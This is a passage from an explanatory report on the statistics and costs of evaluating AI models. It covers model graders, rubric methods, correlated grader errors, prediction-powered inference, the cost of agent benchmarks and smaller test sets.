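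Code-Dev keeps 3,674 criteria about whether the code appears correct. It drops 4,076 about whether the code runs as required and all 566 about whether its output matches the paper's findings. It therefore measures whether an agent can write code that looks right to a reader, and no longer measures replication. Wahi's graders were too lenient when judging whether code looked right.

OpenAI's model o1 scored 43.4 per cent on Code-Dev and 24.4 per cent on the full test with the same scaffold. This gap matters less than the correlation between the two scores. For o1 it was only 0.48, so the Code-Dev score accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation in the full score. This result covers one model, so it does not show how well Code-Dev would rank different models. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev as a noisy preliminary indication. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used it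 for its convenience, taking only a small subset and limiting the agents to an hour. An improvement on that test is evidence of better code-writing, but only weak evidence of better replication.

### RAND's comparison of five methods

PaperBench divides the grading into thousands of small decisions. Dev and colleagues at RAND tested whether such elaborate methods are worth the extra effort by comparing five ways of turning a rubric into a score.

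The simplest of the five methods, single rubric, puts the experts' rubric and the answer into one prompt. In metaprompting, a model first rewrites the rubric with more detailed rules. The list-of-items method checks each item in a separate call and adds up the results. Criteria decomposition has a model split a general rubric into weighted sub-criteria. The fifth method uses DSPy, a program that tries many versions of the prompt and keeps the one with the smallest error on machine-written practice examples.

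Five models graded four datasets that experts had already graded: 235 school essays (PERSUADE), 596 model responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), 48 answers about specialised biology (BioTAQ), and records of agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software (TwistDNA). The table shows the average distance between the models' scores and the experts' score, as a share of the scale, across all five models. Lower is better.

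| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.168 | 0.058 |
| Metaprompting | 0.135 | 0.454 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| List of items | not tested | not tested | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.156 | 0.257 | not tested | not tested |
| DSPy | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.215 | 0.190 |

The single rubric had the lowest average error on three of the four datasets, and Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. On the biology answers, the list of items did better on average because it helped the weaker graders. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. GPT-4.1's rose from 0.120 to 0.144, but with only 48 answers, that rise could easily be due to chance. A company that wants a very cheap grader should probably try both methods.

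These results are weak evidence against the detailed rubrics of HealthBench and PaperBench. A model produced RAND's sub-criteria by splitting up a general essay or safety rubric, whereas physicians and paper authors wrote criteria for one particular case. The biology rubrics were already expert checklists of 1 to 22 items, and GPT-4.1 applied them well in a single prompt.

DSPy's failure is more worrying for anyone who hopes to improve a grader automatically. After DSPy optimised the prompt, four different models had exactly the same error on the DNA orders, 0.188. This would happen if the new prompt made all four give the same scores regardless of the agent's work. Dev and colleagues suspect that DSPy fitted the prompt too closely to the practice examples.

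Wahi saw a similar failure when his program for improving a grader replaced the whole rubric with a meaningless placeholder. The grader stopped producing ratings, and the software filled each gap with a default of 3 out of 5. Since 3 was near the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the program kept the change as an improvement.

RAND also compared GPT-4.1 with a few non-experts. On the essays, its error was 3 points lower than three administrative assistants' error. On the biology answers, it did about as well as three research assistants. Grading 47 essays cost about $0.19 with GPT-4.1 and $300 with a person. The pilot was tiny, but it suggests that hiring untrained people to grade specialised answers is often poor value. The pilot doesn't show how GPT-4.1 compares with another expert, because it used the experts' scores as the standard.

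### Asking several graders

At 2 cents a grade, the health company could afford ten different model graders and take a vote. This would work well if their mistakes were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten graders. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent graders is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

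where n is the number of graders and r the correlation. Ten graders are then worth about 3.5. A hundred would be worth 4.6, and no number of them could be worth more than 4.8. The strongest graders had even more similar errors, including those from different companies. In up to 28 per cent of the comparisons, an evaluator who ignored the shared errors would have declared one system significantly better without enough evidence.

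*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 models as graders on short exercises in everyday inference. On one dataset, all 32 disagreed with the human answer on the same 38 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected, though some items may be hard or have a doubtful human label. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared errors on HealthBench. When a specialised grader made a mistake, three language models repeated it 56 per cent of the time, about twice the baseline rate. A panel of the three never beat the best single grader, but that grader was picked after the results were seen, which favours it.

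Agreement between graders is therefore weak evidence that they are right. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of judicial work, four graders ranked the models almost identically (a concordance of 0.984, where 1 is perfect). The paper takes this to mean that the graders were responding to real differences in quality. That may well be true, but four graders that all favoured confident prose could produce the same result.

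### How a good grader can reverse a ranking

In this example, which uses invented figures, the health company compares two chatbots. Doctors would judge 60 per cent of A's answers and 55 per cent of B's to be right. The model grader accepts 90 per cent of the right answers from both. It also accepts 20 per cent of A's wrong answers and 35 per cent of B's, perhaps because B's answers are longer and more confident.

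If p is the true share of right answers, s the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

observed score = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 60% | 55% |
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20% | 35% |
| Observed score | 62% | 65% |
| Agreement with doctors | 86% | 79% |

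B scores higher than A, although A is better. The grader agrees with the doctors on 82 per cent of all the answers, close to the figure Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4. The company could not tell from that average that the ranking is wrong, and grading more answers would not correct it.

If the grader had accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers from both chatbots, A would have led by 3.5 points instead of 5, and the ranking would still have been correct. B overtakes A once the grader accepts more than about 28 per cent of B's wrong answers. As with faulty test items, errors that affect all models equally don't change the ranking.

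EuroExec's automated grader put six models in the same order as the experts did, while GDPval's did worse on output from OpenAI's own stronger models. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared a strict GPT-5.1 grader with one trained to match physicians. GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for all 11 models, which would not have affected the ranking if it had been equally strict with each. The overall order was similar, but some models changed places.

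To find such a difference, the company must compare the grader with doctors separately for each chatbot. Its planned check of 200 answers is probably too small. With 100 answers from each chatbot, it would contain about 40 wrong answers from A and 45 from B, and the 15-point gap in acceptance rates would have a standard error of nearly 10 points. With 200 from each, the standard error would fall to about 7 points, and the company would have a reasonable chance of detecting the gap. It could also use the doctors' grades to correct the scores statistically.

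Checking 200 answers from each of ten chatbots would cost $30,000, ten times the original budget for checking the grader but a fifth of what doctors would charge to grade everything. Each additional chatbot would cost another $3,000.

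## Combining a few expert ratings with many automated ones

The health company wants to know what share of each chatbot's answers doctors would accept, but it can't afford to have doctors grade them all. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for estimating that share from a few grades from doctors and many automated ones.

The model first grades every answer. Doctors then grade a random sample of the same answers, and the company works out how far the model's grades were from theirs on average. Finally, it uses that average difference to correct the model's overall score. If H is the expert's rating of an answer and G is the cheap rating, then

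estimate = average of G over all answers + average of (H − G) over the answers that experts rated.

This correction would put chatbots A and B back in the right order. The model grader gave A 62 per cent, but in every 100 of A's answers it wrongly accepted 8 and wrongly rejected 6. It therefore overstated A's score by 2 points, and the corrected score is 60. The grader gave B 65 per cent, but in every 100 of B's answers it wrongly accepted about 16 and wrongly rejected about 5. It therefore overstated B's score by about 10 points, and the corrected score is 55.

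The estimate is unbiased however poor the grader is, meaning that its errors would average zero if the company repeated the whole procedure many times. Because the doctors' sample is random, G has the same expected average in the sample as among all the answers. The formula adds and subtracts that average, which leaves the average of H. If the grader accepted every answer, the estimate would equal the doctors' average for their sample. If it accepted or rejected each answer by coin toss, the estimate would still be unbiased but much noisier. When doctors accept half the answers, the company would then need twice as many of their grades for the same precision as it would without a grader.

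An unbiased estimate can also be too imprecise to show which chatbot is better. With 200 grades from doctors for each chatbot and unlimited automated grades, A's corrected lead of 5 points would have a standard error of about 4.1 points, compared with 4.9 points using the doctors' grades alone.

### How many answers the experts should rate

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the best way to divide a budget between the two kinds of rating. The cheap rater rates all T answers at a cost of c_g each, and experts also rate a random share p of them at c_h each. Then

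expected squared error = [Var(H) − MSE + MSE/p] / T

cost = T × (c_g + p × c_h).

MSE is the average squared difference between H and G. For yes/no ratings, it is simply the share of answers on which expert and grader disagree. Var(H) is the variance of the expert ratings, which for yes/no ratings is largest, at 0.25, when experts accept exactly half. A smaller p makes each answer cheaper but bases the correction on fewer expert ratings. The best compromise is

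p = √[(c_g/c_h) × MSE / (Var(H) − MSE)].

The evaluator should drop the automated grader and pay only for expert ratings if the grader's MSE exceeds Var(H) × c_h / (c_h + c_g). This threshold is just below Var(H) when the grader costs much less than an expert. Var(H) is also the mean squared error of always guessing the experts' average rating, so a grader with a larger MSE predicts expert ratings less accurately than that constant guess.

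Suppose doctors accept half of a chatbot's answers, and the model grading those answers agrees with the doctors 90 per cent of the time, so that Var(H) is 0.25 and MSE is 0.10. A doctor's grade costs $15 and the model's costs 15 cents, or 1 per cent as much. The best share of answers for doctors to grade is √(0.01 × 0.10/0.15), or about 8 per cent. The table shows what the company would pay for a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

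| Plan | Answers the model grades | Answers doctors grade | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors only | 0 | 400 | $6,000 |
| Doctors and a 15-cent grader | 2,200 | 180 | $3,030 |
| Doctors and a free grader | Unlimited | 160 | $2,400 |

The grader cuts the budget to about 50 per cent of what it would be without one. A free grader would cut it only to 40 per cent (MSE divided by Var(H)), because the doctors would still have to measure its mistakes. A 15-cent grader that agreed with the doctors 95 per cent of the time would cut the bill to about $1,730. When grading is already this cheap, the company gains more by improving the grader's accuracy than by lowering its price.

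These formulas include only the cost of ratings and assume that more answers are always available. The mixed plan needs 2,200 separate questions, but the company has only 200, which cost $150 each to write. If it had to buy new questions for a single chatbot, it should have doctors grade every answer, because skipping a doctor's grade would save only $15 on a $150 question. Angelopoulos and colleagues leave limited datasets to future work. For now, their method best suits evaluators with a large stock of inputs, such as logged messages from patients.

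### Sending the harder answers to experts

A grader may be nearly always right about some answers and often wrong about others. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also derive a policy that makes each answer's chance of getting an expert rating proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error on that answer, up to a maximum of 100 per cent.

Experts then see too many hard answers, so a plain average of the differences would be biased. The estimator corrects for this by dividing each difference, H − G, by the chance that an expert would rate that answer. If an answer had a 10 per cent chance of being rated, its difference is multiplied by ten.

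The same grader might agree with doctors on 98 per cent of the easy half of the answers and 82 per cent of the hard half, which is still 90 per cent overall. The best policy is then to send doctors about 4 per cent of the easy answers and 11 per cent of the hard ones. This reduces the budget to 41 per cent of the doctors-only cost, compared with 50 per cent when the company ignores difficulty.

To do this, the company must predict which answers are hard. Evaluators usually rely on the grader's own confidence, which was almost the same for right and wrong verdicts in the search-relevance study. A poor prediction does not bias the estimate, as long as every answer has some chance of an expert rating. But if the grader is confidently wrong about an answer that had a 1 per cent chance, and an expert happens to rate it, that mistake counts a hundred times and the estimate becomes erratic.

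Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both policies on real data. One task was to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two models. They took the policies' settings from comparisons between other models. To reach a typical error of 5 points, the policy that targets hard answers needed about 40 per cent of the budget required when using only expensive ratings. On a version of the data with only the easiest and hardest cases, it needed about 50 per cent.

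In this task, however, the expensive rater was the majority vote of ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash rather than a person, and the cheap rater was a small model trained to predict Gemini's choices. Doctors' choices might be harder to predict. Both policies also saved money when the researchers used human ratings of whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a document, but targeting hard answers was only slightly better than a fixed share. On human ratings of machine-written summaries, the cheap rater was poor, and the savings were small even when the policy was given the cheap rater's exact errors.

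An evaluator with no earlier ratings can't calculate the best share in advance, because it depends on the MSE and Var(H), which can only be estimated from expert ratings. Angelopoulos and colleagues solve this by having experts rate the first 200 items and estimating the settings from those ratings. The 200 ratings still count towards the final estimate, but they are bought at full price. In the health company's example, the ideal plan needs only 180 grades from doctors. Starting with 200 would raise the bill from $3,030 to about $4,500, so the saving would shrink from a half to a quarter. For a standard error of 1 point, which would take 2,500 grades from doctors alone, the company would still save about 46 per cent with the same start.

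The fixed share is a good starting point for most companies. It doesn't require an estimate of how hard each answer is, and it did better than expert ratings alone in all the experiments.

### What a weak grader can still save

At 68 per cent agreement the MSE would be 0.32, more than the variance of 0.25, so the estimator above would gain nothing. This level of agreement is realistic for difficult work. GDPval's automated grader agreed with professionals 65.7 per cent of the time, on a slightly different measure that allowed ties.

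A weighted version called PPI++ can still make some use of the grader. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes both versions. PPI++ replaces G with λG in both averages, and the evaluator chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the grader. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased because the formula still adds and subtracts the same quantity.

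With the best λ and unlimited automated ratings, the evaluator saves a share ρ² of the expert ratings, where ρ is the correlation between H and G. If the doctors and the grader each accept half the answers, ρ is twice their agreement rate minus 1. At 68 per cent agreement, ρ is 0.36 and ρ² is about 0.13, so the company would save at most 13 per cent of the doctors' grades. The table gives the budget for this evenly split case as a share of what experts alone would cost.

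| Agreement with experts | Unweighted, grader at 1% of expert price | Unweighted, free grader | Weighted, grader at 1% | Weighted, free grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 87% |
| 80% | 88% | 80% | 74% | 64% |
| 90% | 50% | 40% | 46% | 36% |
| 95% | 29% | 20% | 28% | 19% |

Weighting helps most with graders of middling quality. It adds little to a very good grader, and a very weak grader's ratings contain little useful information to recover.

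### The factor-of-two limit

Evaluators most want help with the newest models, which may be better than any available grader. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) asked how much an automated grader could reduce the number of expert ratings needed in that situation.

They first show how badly uncorrected grades can rank models. Suppose a weaker model grades yes/no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and the stronger models are right wherever it is right. When a stronger model correctly answers a question that the grader got wrong, the grader marks that answer wrong. The best model therefore gets the lowest score, and the whole ranking is reversed. In a less extreme test, Llama 3 70B supplied the answer key for ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It was right on 79 per cent of the questions, but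 the ranking it produced was far from the true one.

Dorner and colleagues then prove two results about corrected grades. First, no unbiased method can reduce the number of expert labels by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), however many automated grades it uses. The weighted estimator reaches this limit. Second, ρ² is at most one half if the grader's agreement with the experts is at least 50 per cent but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. Together, these results imply that a grader no better than the model it judges can save at most half the expert labels.

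The saving in doctors' grades is limited when the grader makes as many mistakes as the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time and the grader agrees with doctors 90 per cent of the time. In 100 answers, the chatbot gets 10 wrong and the grader misjudges 10. At best, the grader catches all 10 wrong answers and raises 10 false alarms, so only half of the 20 answers it flags are wrong. ρ² is then 0.44, and the company needs 44 per cent fewer grades from doctors. If the grader instead misses 5 wrong answers and raises 5 false alarms, ρ² falls to about 0.20.

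The limit does not apply to the earlier worked example, where the grader also agreed with doctors 90 per cent of the time but the chatbot was right only half the time, and the grader halved the bill. If the chatbot improves to being right 90 per cent of the time, Var(H) falls to 0.09, below the grader's MSE of 0.10, and the unweighted estimator saves nothing. A company that measured its grader's value on last year's chatbot could therefore badly overestimate its savings on this year's.

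Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving on real data. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 and human experts each chose the better of two chatbot replies, the saving came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU it was often much smaller, and it exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the grader give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but Llama 3.1 405B still saved less than a factor of two when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The proof does not depend on these particular models, which are now old.

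The factor-of-two limit on savings assumes that experts rate a uniformly random sample, that the estimate is unbiased, and that judging is about as hard as doing the task. The last assumption often fails. For example, a grader with a physician's checklist may judge a medical answer well without being able to write one. Dorner and colleagues accept that the saving can exceed a factor of two for such tasks. They show that, for the unweighted-or-weighted family of estimators, a grader that makes half as many errors as the evaluated model could save up to a factor of four.

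### Methods from 2026

Later methods mostly relax one of these assumptions. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give up strict unbiasedness. They jointly estimate the model's failure rate, the share of failures the grader catches and the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags. They keep the grader's two rates within a plausible range set by the human labels. This makes the estimate steadier when there are few labels, but biases it if the true rates lie outside the range.

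Shen and colleagues report that their method's mean squared error was up to about 9 per cent lower than that of comparable methods. When they grouped the answers by the grader's confidence and fitted each group separately, the error was up to about 30 per cent lower than that of the best alternative. Collecting roughly 40 per cent more expert labels would achieve the same 30 per cent reduction, so the method is useful but far from replacing the experts.

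A single weight for all answers can also waste information. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) note that the gains from PPI++ are often small in practice. One reason is that a grader may be informative about some inputs and misleading about others. If it favours long answers, it might agree with doctors about complicated questions and disagree about simple ones, leaving an overall correlation near zero. Their method finds the inputs where the grader helps and ignores its ratings elsewhere. The estimate stays unbiased because the same filter applies to both averages.

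Evaluators can also choose between graders at different prices. Cowen-Breen and colleagues give a method for calculating how many ratings to buy from each, and in which combinations. For example, evaluators can use a cheap model to estimate an expensive model's average rating, then use that estimate to help estimate the experts' average. In their experiments, the method relied mainly on cheap graders when the budget was small and added better ones as the budget grew.

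Rankings from public votes need another adjustment, because sites such as Arena often use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, divide each vote by the chance that the site would choose that comparison, so that frequently compared pairs don't have too much influence on the ranking. They show that, based on human votes, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th. Their method cut costs by up to 53 per cent in simulations. They also prove that, unless the grader is perfect, the site must keep collecting some human votes on randomly chosen pairs.

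Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated what share of a search engine's top four results were relevant. With human labels for 30 queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's grades for 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about as much as labelling 18 more queries would have. The grades cost $946, or around $50 for each labelled query they replaced. Grades from the cheaper Claude 3 Haiku cost $79 and replaced about 10 labelled queries.

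Most of Sonnet's grades were unnecessary. Divekar found that 3,000 queries gave nearly the same standard error as 60,000. At the same price per query, grading 3,000 would have cost about $47. Once an evaluator has roughly 100 automated grades for each human one, further money is better spent on human labels.

Divekar also reports a check against real use at Amazon. Combining 100 human labels with 8,400 automated grades identified the best of three versions of a search system, and a live trial confirmed the ranking, with daily sales about 4 per cent higher for the winner. The uncorrected grades were so inflated for all three versions that they could not distinguish them. This is only one case, and a random guess would have had a one in three chance of picking the winner, but few evaluations are checked against real use at all.

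### What the correction takes for granted

All these methods estimate the average expert rating, so the result is only as valid as that rating. If the doctors give higher grades to confident answers, the correction will reproduce that preference. If a model grader detects a dangerous dose that the doctors missed, the correction will count that as an error by the grader.

Divekar points out that the answers experts rate must come from the same population as the rest of the answers. That population must also suit the claim the evaluation is meant to support.

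Disagreement between experts also limits the savings. *Judging the Judges* (2024), which tested 11 models as graders, reports that people often agree so little about preferences and complex answers that it is hard to judge the graders. If two professionals agree on 71 per cent of evenly split yes/no verdicts, about the rate in GDPval, their ratings have a correlation of 0.42. Even a grader that perfectly predicted the profession's average opinion of each answer could then save at most 42 per cent of single-expert ratings, because the rest of the variation comes from which expert gave the rating.

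The health company could pay several doctors to discuss each answer and agree on a verdict, which would make H more reliable and easier to predict. The doctors would still be reading transcripts, though, so they could judge whether the chatbot should have sent a patient to hospital but not whether the patient would have understood the advice and gone.

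## Running fewer items and fewer repetitions

The health company pays only $50 to run each chatbot on its 200 questions, so it has little reason to economise on runs. But running an agent through a benchmark just once can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

### How running a test became expensive

HELM, the Stanford suite that cost $38,000 in commercial fees in 2022, tested 30 models on 42 scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising news. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, commercial fees ranged from $85 to $10,926 per model, and each open model took between 540 and 4,200 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). Including computing time, the total for all 30 models was roughly $100,000.

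Developers also test a model many times during training. Pythia, a family of 16 open models, includes 154 saved versions of each, so running one benchmark on all of them takes 2,464 evaluations. Testing that many versions of a model can cost more than training it.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of a little under $2 each, but the cost per run varied widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected the costs of testing one agent on a whole benchmark.

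| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (repairing software) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| GAIA (questions that need web research) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 |

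The highest costs would have been higher if the leaderboard had included every test. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected that run to cost about $20,000.

Agents cost more because they work in a loop. An agent reads the task, chooses an action such as opening a web page, reads the result and chooses again. Each step is another call to the model, which usually has to reread everything that has happened so far. The leaderboard's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens (the fragments of words that developers charge for), or about 115,000 per run. An agent can also get stuck repeating a useless action, which adds to the bill. The evaluator has to provide a separate computer environment for each run. Before the leaderboard's software standardised the work, setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week.

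### The choice of scaffold

An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold scored 40 per cent for $1,577, while GPT-5 with another scored 42 per cent for $171. Kapoor and colleagues present this as an effect of the scaffold, but the two agents also used different models, which have different prices.

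The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes cleaner evidence from an analysis by Epoch AI. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Differences this large often exceed the gap between competing models.

A company can test its finished product with the scaffold its customers will use, but an evaluator measuring what a model is capable of has to try several scaffolds and pay for a full run with each. Using one general-purpose scaffold for everything is cheaper but tends to make models look weaker. In the leaderboard's comparisons, the general-purpose scaffold cost less in 20 of 24 cases, while benchmark-specific scaffolds scored higher in 9 of 12 cases on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini.

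Spending more on reasoning does not reliably raise scores either. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher settings for how much a model reasons before acting, and in 21 of 36 comparisons the higher setting did not improve scores.

Some paid runs yield information about the test setup instead of the agent. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. After paying for the runs, Kapoor and colleagues also had a model search the logs and found that one customer-service scaffold included real test items among its worked examples. This suggests that evaluators should read a few logs before paying for the remaining runs.

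### Predicting a full score from 100 items

The simplest way to save money is to run a random sample of the items. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score on n items is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 50 per cent accuracy, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 items and 1.6 points for 1,000. Two models tested on separate sets of 100 items would have to differ by about 14 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Testing both models on the same items usually makes smaller differences detectable, because items that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

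Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, tried to do better by learning from models that other people had already tested. For the general-knowledge test MMLU, they collected the item-by-item results of 395 models and used three-quarters of them to fit an item-response model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·θ + β)).

Here θ is a list of the model's abilities, α is how strongly the item draws on each ability, and β is how hard the item is. The fitting program adjusts all three until the predicted probabilities match the recorded right and wrong answers as closely as possible.

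Polo and colleagues then sorted the items into 100 clusters with similar values of α and β. From each cluster they picked the item closest to the centre and weighted it by the cluster's share of the benchmark. A new model answers only these 100 items. The weighted average of its answers gives one estimate of the full score. The answers are also used to estimate the model's abilities, θ, and the formula then gives its chance of answering each remaining item correctly. The final estimate combines the weighted average with these predictions.

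For example, suppose there were only three clusters, containing 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the items. A model that correctly answers the items chosen from the first and third clusters gets a weighted average of 70 per cent. If the formula predicts 64 per cent and the two estimates are weighted equally, the final estimate is 67 per cent. In practice, the formula's estimate gets more weight when the formula has predicted other models' scores well.

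Estimates from 100 carefully selected items of MMLU's 14,000 were wrong by about 2 points on average, and almost never by more than 4. A random sample would need roughly 400 items to reach the same average error at 50 per cent accuracy. Careful selection therefore reduces the number of items needed by a factor of about four. The rest of the 140-fold reduction is possible because MMLU has far more items than an average error of 2 points requires.

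### What HELM could lose without changing the ranking

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, asked how much of HELM was needed to rank models. They repeatedly resampled its results and checked how much the rankings changed. They also designed Flash-HELM, which estimates a new model's rank from a few examples, then runs more only if the model seems to be near the top. Flash-HELM used up to 200 times less computation, with minor changes to the ranking.

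Their results also indicate that an evaluator who needs to save money should use fewer examples in each scenario rather than drop whole scenarios. Removing examples did little harm, but removing scenarios quickly made the rankings unreliable. This resembles the finding from American schools that pupils' results varied mainly from task to task.

Flash-HELM nearly reproduces a ranking that was already uncertain at the top, where buyers look first. With very few examples, HELM sorted models into groups of about two to five neighbours, and even the full benchmark could not reliably identify the best model. HELM scored each model by how often it beat the others, so removing a weak model from the comparison could change the leader.

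### When the new model is better than the old ones

The method of Polo and colleagues assumes that items that were hard for earlier models will also be hard for a new one. They warn that it may fail if capabilities jump, or if a model gets simple questions wrong but complicated ones right. It worked well in their test on newer models, but the models in their main MMLU illustration were all released within three weeks of each other, and the newer ones were not necessarily better than those used for fitting.

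*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) ran a harder test. It fitted several prediction methods, including the one from *tinyBenchmarks*, to models from the weaker half or the weaker 70 per cent, then used a tenth of the items to predict the scores of the best 30 per cent. A plain random sample did better than every method except AIPW, which corrects its predictions with the model's actual answers on a random sample, much as prediction-powered inference corrects a model grader. AIPW was not clearly better than the random sample alone.

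This matters because the strongest new model is usually the one people want to test. An evaluator cannot detect the problem from the 100 answers, which look the same whether or not the formula still fits. For a multiple-choice test, where running another 300 items costs very little, a random sample seems the safer choice for a new leading model. The curated set is better for checking many similar versions of one model during development.

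### Smaller savings for agents

Ndzomga looked for a similar shortcut for agents in records from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. His rule is to run a new agent only on tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier agents solved. Tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to distinguish them. In item-response theory, the information in a yes/no result is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 when half of agents succeed, but only about 0.05 when 95 per cent do.

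The rule removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks, which cuts the cost of testing by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3 (the Hugging Face post rounds this to 2 to 3.5). On the six benchmarks in the cost table above, the median bill for one agent would fall from $723 to about $276. Agent benchmarks start with dozens or hundreds of tasks, while a language test may have thousands, so the savings are much smaller than those for HELM, and each remaining task still takes a full run.

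Smaller sets of items predicted agents' rankings better than their scores. Across several ways of separating old agents from new ones, the rank correlation with the full benchmark was between 0.90 and 0.96. The predictions explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores in the easiest comparison, 65 per cent for unfamiliar scaffolds and 54 per cent in the hardest. These figures use whichever selection method worked best on each benchmark. Ndzomga's own rule averaged a rank correlation of 0.94, with a worst case of 0.87.

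The correlation of 0.94 is inflated because the selected tasks are part of the benchmark they are supposed to predict. If every result were a coin toss and the agents did not differ, scores on 21 of the 50 tasks would still have a correlation of about 0.65 with the total. The comparisons also include both weak and strong agents, which makes it easy to get most of the ranking right. The evidence supports using a reduced test to keep a long leaderboard up to date cheaply, but it does not show that such a test can determine which of the two best agents is better.

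Ndzomga recommends reporting only rankings from the reduced set and occasionally running the full benchmark to check them. The evaluator needs full results from 5 to 10 agents, preferably about 15, before starting. The rule failed on one coding benchmark, SciCode, where only 4 of 65 tasks fell in the middle range. A sudden rise in capability can cause the same failure on other benchmarks by making tasks of medium difficulty easy for every new agent.

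### Tests that train a model

Some benchmarks are hard to shrink because each result requires training a model. Researchers use The Well, a collection of physics simulations, to test new designs for models that predict how physical systems behave. According to the Hugging Face post, testing one design means training it on 16 datasets with five settings for each, and every run takes 12 hours on an H100, a powerful GPU. The 80 runs take 960 GPU hours and cost about $2,400. Nobody has a general method for compressing such tests while keeping the ranking. Evaluators can cut the training short or skip steps, but they may then measure something else, as with the version of PaperBench that never runs the agent's code.

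*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check on this. It asks agents to invent better machine-learning methods in 140 tasks, from training language models to controlling robots. Many of the tasks would cost too much to run at full size, so *MLS-Bench* scales them down as little as possible and accepts the smaller version only if existing methods rank in the same order as in the published research. For example, if method A beat B and B beat C on a large model, it rejects a small version that puts C first.

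This is a sensible minimum, and other designers could easily copy it. But each task may have only three existing methods, and three methods would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. Ranking old methods correctly also doesn't guarantee that a new one will keep its advantage at full scale. Lyu and colleagues note that methods that help small models often fail to help large ones. They reduce this risk by testing each method in at least three settings, and by repeating tests when results vary a lot.

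The full benchmark takes 704.7 H100 hours, or about $1,760 at the Hugging Face post's price of $2.50 an hour. A 30-task version takes 99.2 hours, or about $250, not counting the fees for running the agents. The designers chose the 30 tasks to be challenging and to cover all 12 research areas, so a score on the short version should not be read as an estimate of the score on the full benchmark.

### What repeated runs measure

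An agent may solve a task today and fail the same task tomorrow. *τ-bench* (2024), the customer-service benchmark from which TAU-bench Airline comes, introduced a measure of this. An agent talks to a simulated customer and must follow the rules of an airline or a shop. The measure, pass^k, is the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds c times in n runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

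pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

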